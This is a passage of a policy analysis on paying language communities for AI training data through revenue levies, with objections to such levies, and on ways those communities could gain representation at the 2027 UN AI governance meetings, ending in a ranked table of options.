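At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed raising $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. A 0.1% levy on revenue could raise that in a year only if the companies paying it had combined revenue of $3 trillion. The fund would treat data as something developing countries lack, so it might well pay for collecting more of it without anyone checking whether speakers agree.

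### Objections to making companies pay

#### Nobody can trace an answer to a recording

A speech model combines what it learned from thousands of hours of audio. Researchers can estimate how much one recording affected one result, but for large models the methods take a lot of computing power and are imprecise. This is a serious problem for any scheme that pays each time a recording is used.

This is much less of a problem for a levy on revenue. For decades, many European countries have added a small charge to the price of blank tapes, discs and other devices to compensate authors for private copying, without knowing what each buyer copied. A company that had to pay for each hour of Suba it used could also save money by leaving Suba out, whereas a levy on total revenue would cost it the same either way. But a company that uses very little data from small languages would pay the same rate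 as one that uses a lot, and the drug industry makes a similar objection to the Cali Fund.

#### Payment can become a licence to take

A company that pays into the Cali Fund is entitled to a certificate stating that it has shared its benefits fairly for that year, and it cannot be expected to pay more under the scheme. A similar certificate for language data could let OpenAI answer Te Hiku Media's complaint by proving that it had paid. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the scheme must not become "another route" for taking genetic resources without prior informed consent.

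The most serious objection to relying on a levy alone is that some communities don't want to sell. But a government can combine a levy with a right to refuse. The Cali Fund's rules leave national laws on access in place, so a country can still demand consent before anyone collects a plant. For language data, companies could pay the levy for what they have already copied and ask before they record or scrape anything new. Under India's proposed royalty scheme, by contrast, copyright holders would get money but could not refuse.

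#### Governments may keep the money

A fund that paid Turkey's government on behalf of Kurdish speakers might do little for Kurdish. Under the Cali Fund's rules, money for Indigenous peoples can go through government authorities or directly to institutions that the peoples choose. The Yerevan draft adds mixed arrangements but again makes all of these routes subject to national law. It also divides most of the half meant for Indigenous peoples among countries by the same formula as the rest, so a people's share depends largely on the biodiversity of the state it lives in.

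A language fund could reduce this risk by letting associations apply without their government's approval. Governments would have to agree to create the fund, and they would probably resist, because several already object to outside money for minorities. The makeup of the expert group that worked on the Cali Fund's formula offers a partial model. The convention's parties were to nominate 15 of the 26 experts, and Indigenous peoples and local communities were to nominate seven, one from each of their regions.

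#### Open research may suffer

Researchers at Makerere University can now download speech data without asking anyone for permission. If every collection required registration, a contract and a fee, some would give up, and small languages already have few researchers. Exempting public institutions from payment, as the Cali Fund does, would still leave them with the registration and contracts.

The exemption also creates a loophole. A company could pay a university to collect recordings, wait for it to publish them, and then train a commercial model on them. To close the loophole, the duty to pay would have to apply to whoever sells the product, no matter who collected the data. The researchers at Makerere could then keep publishing freely, and Google would owe the levy when it used their recordings.

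## How could language communities get a voice in AI negotiations?

Speaking time is the easiest thing for language communities to win before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets again in May 2027, but it gives them the least power because governments will negotiate the text among themselves. A friendly government can give a community more influence by putting the community's representative on its delegation, but few language communities have an obvious representative.

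### What governments will decide in 2027

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May. Its co-chairs, UN ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, will lead the preparations, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Under the resolution that created the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they choose the main topics.

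Unlike the first co-chairs, they must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs must consider contributions from outside government, but only governments decide what is agreed. A language community could therefore make a good case in New York without influencing the wording.

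Switzerland has more freedom with its AI summit, also due in 2027, because the host decides whom to invite. According to Global Network Initiative, Rémy Friedmann of the Swiss foreign ministry has said that the organisers will bring people in by connecting existing communities, not by creating new ones. That saves time and money, but it favours language communities that already have an organisation.

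### Speaking places

According to the United Nations, governments and others had to sign up in advance to speak in the thematic sessions of the first Dialogue. The new co-chairs could reserve some speaking places for language communities without a General Assembly vote, though they would not want to annoy governments. The Swiss government could do the same at its summit.

According to Global Network Initiative, the five civil-society coalitions that assessed the first Dialogue want civil society "adequately represented" among the plenary speakers, with "special attention" to organisations of Indigenous peoples, ethnic groups and others. Their list does not include language communities as such. They also ask for a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get to speak. For speakers of a small language, a recorded statement with subtitles would be enough and would cost almost nothing.

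Reserved places could easily go to people the organisers already know. The co-chairs decide what goes in the summary, so even a good speech may not appear in it. Publishing every request alongside the summary would make it harder for them to leave out an awkward one unnoticed.

### A funded caucus with interpretation

Language communities could form a caucus, a group of delegates who meet beforehand to agree on what to ask for. Indigenous peoples already use caucuses at the UN. In July 2026, Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku from the Ryukyu Islands presented the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' joint statement on AI, *EMRIP19* (2026). According to the UN's automatic transcript, the caucus asked for "full and effective participation" and argued that a community's consent means more than a click on terms that many members may not understand.

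A caucus of language communities needs a donor more than a vote. The General Assembly's resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries, provided the contributions are public. No budget for such a caucus seems to exist. If travel and a week's accommodation cost $5,000 per delegate, 30 delegates would cost $150,000 before interpretation. Interpreters couldn't cover 30 small languages, but they could cover a few widely shared ones, such as Swahili and Hindi, so that delegates could at least bargain without English.

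Visas may be a bigger problem than money. The American government has made it increasingly difficult for delegates from developing countries to get visas, according to Mongabay's *War, climate change and AI on the agenda* (2026), and the five coalitions want the UN secretariat to help. Delegates without visas could meet in Nairobi and join by video, though the sessions would run past midnight there. If Microsoft paid for the caucus, delegates might also hesitate to ask what data the company had trained its models on.

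### Nominees on the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly won't appoint a full new Scientific Panel before either 2027 meeting, because the present members serve until 11 February 2029, according to the Minkara page of the UN's information centre in Washington.

The rules call for "due consideration" of governments' nominations and don't mention nominations from communities. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed the candidates last time, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Publishing the nominations would partly address that complaint and show whether anyone had proposed a candidate from a language community.

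While governments were designing the UN AI panel, Tech Policy Press' *Why the UN AI Panel Must Include Marginalized Voices* argued that success "depends on who gets a seat at the table". But members serve in a personal capacity, so a Māori member could explain what Māori organisations want, though not take instructions from them.

The panel can act sooner, without waiting for new members. It may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could ask Te Hiku Media and others how companies obtain language data, and publish the findings before the New York meeting. The panel could decide to do this on its own. The cost would depend on the study, but the UN secretariat has to support the panel from existing resources.

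### A place in a government's delegation

A single willing government can bring a community's representative into the room where states negotiate, which no other option for May 2027 does. This costs roughly as much as sending one more traveller. Finland and Norway have brought Sámi representatives to environmental talks this way.

Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist who attended the first Dialogue, wants African governments to make Indigenous peoples "formal participants in AI governance", as Dialogue Earth's *Q&A* reports. Ibrahim was talking mainly about national policy, but a government that followed this advice would also have suitable Indigenous participants to send to New York.

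The drawback is that a delegate speaks for the government. At a UN panel on Indigenous peoples and AI in July 2026, Emily Pugin, a diplomat from the Kombumerri people, spoke for Australia. She endorsed Indigenous data sovereignty and mentioned Australia's planned AI Safety Institute. Later that morning, Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council, which is independent of the Australian government, made a criticism that an official speaking for Australia could hardly have made. She said the council had looked up the institute and found no Indigenous researchers or projects.

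### A standing advisory body

Speakers on the same panel wanted something more permanent. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, called for "a standing working group". The organisation Action for Human Rights proposed a council with a veto over public-sector AI projects, apparently one for each country. An article in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* recommends giving Indigenous people decision-making power on the bodies that set standards and audit AI systems.

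A formal UN body would need a General Assembly resolution. September 2027 is a good time to ask for one, because governments may then decide whether to renew the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. But several governments have resisted much weaker proposals on Indigenous participation, and the UN is short of money. Kotierk (2026), who chairs the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, writes that "financial constraints are growing".

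The body could also turn out to be useless. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the new UN structures to avoid what CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* calls "symbolic advisory bodies". The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues has advised the UN since 2002 and is still looking for ways to be more effective. It gathered recommendations from Indigenous organisations for its 2026 report, *A Systemic Assessment Report*.

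### A regional route

The African Union (AU) could agree on a common position and take it to the United Nations, where its members have 54 votes. The AU already has a language agency, the African Academy of Languages in Mali, with expert commissions for languages that cross borders, including Hausa and Kiswahili. A commission could draft a sentence on consent, but the AU's member governments would have to adopt it. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost.

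The Masakhane African Languages Hub is the most ambitious advocate for African languages at the Dialogue. According to Research ICT Africa, it wants reform at the Dialogue to put community and human dignity first, and aims to set standards for governments. CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, backs the civil-society demand that communities steward their own data. A common African Union position could combine that demand with the hub's technical knowledge.

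African governments might prefer to claim for themselves the right to steward data. A speaker from an African Indigenous organisation told the July panel that Indigenous peoples on the continent still lack recognition in national law. Binding rules also take a long time. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it took effect only in 2023. Agreeing on a common position for one meeting would be much quicker, but governments could drop it afterwards.

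### A UNESCO instrument on language data

Vasily Nemechkin, a legal scholar from Russia, asked the July panel for "an international document" on Indigenous peoples and AI and a way to file complaints. He suggested UNESCO's 2021 principles as a starting point. Arista agreed that the world needs such a document. UNESCO would be a sensible body to write it and could build on its draft roadmap on multilingualism.

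Governments at UNESCO's General Conference would have to ask for a new recommendation and then adopt it at a later session. They asked for the one on AI ethics in 2019 and adopted it in 2021. The next conference is in late 2027, so a new recommendation could realistically be adopted in 2029. A simple majority is enough, and the United States will have left UNESCO by then. There seems to be no published figure for the cost.

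UNESCO also has a precedent that covers more than Indigenous peoples. When a government nominates a tradition for UNESCO's list of intangible heritage, it must show that the community concerned has given free, prior and informed consent. But the government collects the evidence, so it can choose whom to ask. A UNESCO recommendation on language data would have the same weakness unless communities could send objections directly to UNESCO. Even if well written, it would not bind companies, and governments could weaken it by making every right subject to national law.

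### Who may speak for a language?

All of these options require someone to decide whose claim to represent a language is good enough. Four kinds of bodies make such claims, and they have different strengths.

Elected Indigenous bodies can show that voters chose them, but those voters qualify as members of a people, whether or not they speak its language. In Norway, someone who identifies as Sámi can vote for the Sámi Parliament if they, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent spoke Sámi at home. Many voters therefore speak no Sámi. Speakers of Northern Sámi can also easily outvote speakers of the smaller Sámi languages.

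Language academies usually know more about spelling than about what speakers want, and their members often choose their own successors. In Guatemala, by contrast, each of the country's 22 Mayan language communities elects a local board and has a member on the governing council of the Academy of Mayan Languages.

Research networks such as Masakhane, the community of African language technologists that the hub grew out of, understand best what a company can do with a recording. But speakers did not elect them, and the hub's partners include Microsoft and Google.org. The hub hopes to deliver technology in more than 50 of Africa's over 2,000 languages by 2030, so speakers of most African languages would have to trust researchers who aren't yet working on their language. Arista complained at the July panel that computer scientists and linguists lead many language projects, and that few of them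 are fluent speakers.

Governments can negotiate and pass laws, which the other bodies can't, but often have interests that conflict with those of their speakers.

#### Māori and Sámi

Māori have an unusually good candidate to represent their language. Te Mātāwai, created by a New Zealand law of 2016, leads work on the language in Māori communities. Tribes appoint seven of its 13 members, Māori language organisations appoint four, and a government minister appoints two. If Māori gave it the task, it could give or withhold consent with much more authority than a radio station or a ministry. It would probably want advice from Te Hiku Media and from Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation with its own rules for governing data. A University of Auckland delegate recommended those rules to the July panel.

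New Zealand's government is a poor substitute, because its statement to the same panel was about Māori businesses and economic growth and didn't mention consent or control of data.

The Sámi have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and the Saami Council also includes organisations from Russia. A joint delegation could take its mandate from the parliaments, but it should include speakers of the smaller Sámi languages, whom a majority vote might leave out.

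#### Hausa

Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Niger, but no elected body represents all of them. Niger's unelected military government made Hausa the national language in 2025. The Hausa commission of the African Union's language academy works across the border, but its members are experts rather than elected representatives.

A mixed delegation would probably work best. The Hausa commission could send a linguist, writers' and broadcasters' associations from both countries could each choose someone, and Masakhane could supply a technical adviser. The delegates should present themselves as Hausa speakers, say who backs them, and report their disagreements. They could credibly ask for disclosure of training sources, which hardly any speaker would oppose, but not sell a licence for the whole language.

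#### A small language with no organisation

A language with 3,000 speakers in a dozen villages might have no association to represent it, and its best recordings might belong to a Bible publisher. The government could appoint a spokesperson, or a linguist who once spent a year there could volunteer, but neither would have much right to speak for the community.

A better process would start in the villages:

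1. Someone from outside, perhaps a university with no stake in the data, explains in the language how companies use recordings and what the negotiators are discussing.
2. Each village holds an open meeting, with a separate one for women or young people if they would otherwise keep quiet.
3. The villages choose two delegates for one negotiation, with written instructions that list any disagreements.
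4. The delegates report back, and their mandate ends.

This is slow, and doing it for thousands of languages would be very expensive. Mexico's government told the July panel that it plans to consult 16,728 communities on a single draft law. International negotiators could instead hold meetings for a small sample of languages. Participants at a July 2026 workshop in Geneva effectively suggested this when they proposed a "citizens' track" with a published casebook of such work.

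An independent UN expert could raise the shared concerns of the other communities, much as UNICEF speaks for children. The UN already has a special rapporteur on minority issues, whose mandate covers linguistic minorities whether or not they are Indigenous. The rapporteur could argue for a right to refuse, but should not be able to consent on anyone's behalf.

#### How strong a mandate is enough?

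| Claimant | Māori or Sámi | Hausa | Small language with no organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected or tribal body | Best claim to give or refuse consent | None covers all speakers | None |
| Language academy or commission | Strong if communities choose the members | Useful across borders, but experts only | None |
| Researchers' network | Technical adviser | Technical adviser | Can explain the technology |
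| Government | Has the vote, may disagree | Two governments, each with part of the speakers | Has the vote, may never have asked |

Organisers can let people from a language community take part without first finding one perfect representative. To speak for three minutes, a person should only have to disclose who sent and paid them, and two rival associations can both have a turn. To negotiate wording, delegates should have instructions from an organisation or a series of open meetings. Consenting for a whole community should require the strongest proof of authority, and nobody should be able to sign without it, because a mistake can't be undone once a company has trained on the data.

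### Are there good reasons to refuse?

More seats can slow decisions down. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the "inclusivity" that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. If a two-day meeting had 12 hours of speaking time, giving three minutes to each of 193 governments would take up nearly ten of them. Three minutes for each of 7,000 languages would take 350 hours, but ten places shared through a caucus would take only half an hour. The delay would be more serious if every community had a veto over the text, but none of the options here would give them one.

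Attending without a vote can also make other people's decisions look more legitimate. The campaigners whose statement CIPESA published believe that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy", and a photograph of Indigenous delegates beside technology executives could help to hide that. This is a good reason to refuse some invitations. Communities can reduce the risk by insisting beforehand on publishing their own statement, including what they asked for and didn't get, and by remaining free to walk out. But if they stay away altogether, governments will still agree on their common understandings without them.

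The objection that elected governments already represent their speakers is strong for Estonian but much weaker for minority languages. At the July panel, Rajkumar Roat, a member of India's parliament, rejected the Indian government's position that India has no distinct Indigenous peoples. Roat and the government were both elected, but only the government casts India's vote at the UN. The objection is a good reason not to let community delegates outvote governments, which answer to far more people, but it is not a reason to deny the delegates a hearing, especially when companies get one.

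### Which options are worth pursuing?

The rankings below are judgements, and 1 is the most feasible or most powerful. Feasibility means the chance that the people who must agree to an option will agree. Power means how much the option could change what governments or companies do.

| Option | Who must agree | Feasibility | Power | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved speaking places | Co-chairs, or the Swiss hosts | 1 | 7 | 2027 |
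| Place in a state delegation | One government | 2 | 3 | 2027 |
| Funded caucus | A donor and the organisers | 3 | 5 | 2027 |
| Nominees on the Scientific Panel | Secretary-general and General Assembly | 4 | 6 | 2029 |
| Regional position | Most governments in the region | 5 | 2 | 2027 |
| UNESCO instrument | A majority of UNESCO's members | 6 | 1 | 2029 |
| Standing advisory body | General Assembly | 7 | 4 | After September 2027 |

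The two rankings differ most on speaking places and the UNESCO instrument. Organisers can easily grant a speech because it commits nobody to anything. A right to decide on the use of language data is hard to win because governments and companies would have to give something up. A standing advisory body does badly because communities would have to fight for a General Assembly resolution and would get only the right to advise.

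A place in a delegation is the best compromise, but only for communities on good terms with their government. The Sámi in Norway could probably get one, while Kurdish speakers in Turkey almost certainly couldn't. A caucus can partly make up for this by agreeing on one sentence and finding any government willing to propose it. Brazil is an obvious choice because its ambassador raised consent and a fair share of the benefits at the first Dialogue. The caucus would have to reach Brazil's diplomats before the consultations among governments finish, which may mean starting well before the meeting in New York.
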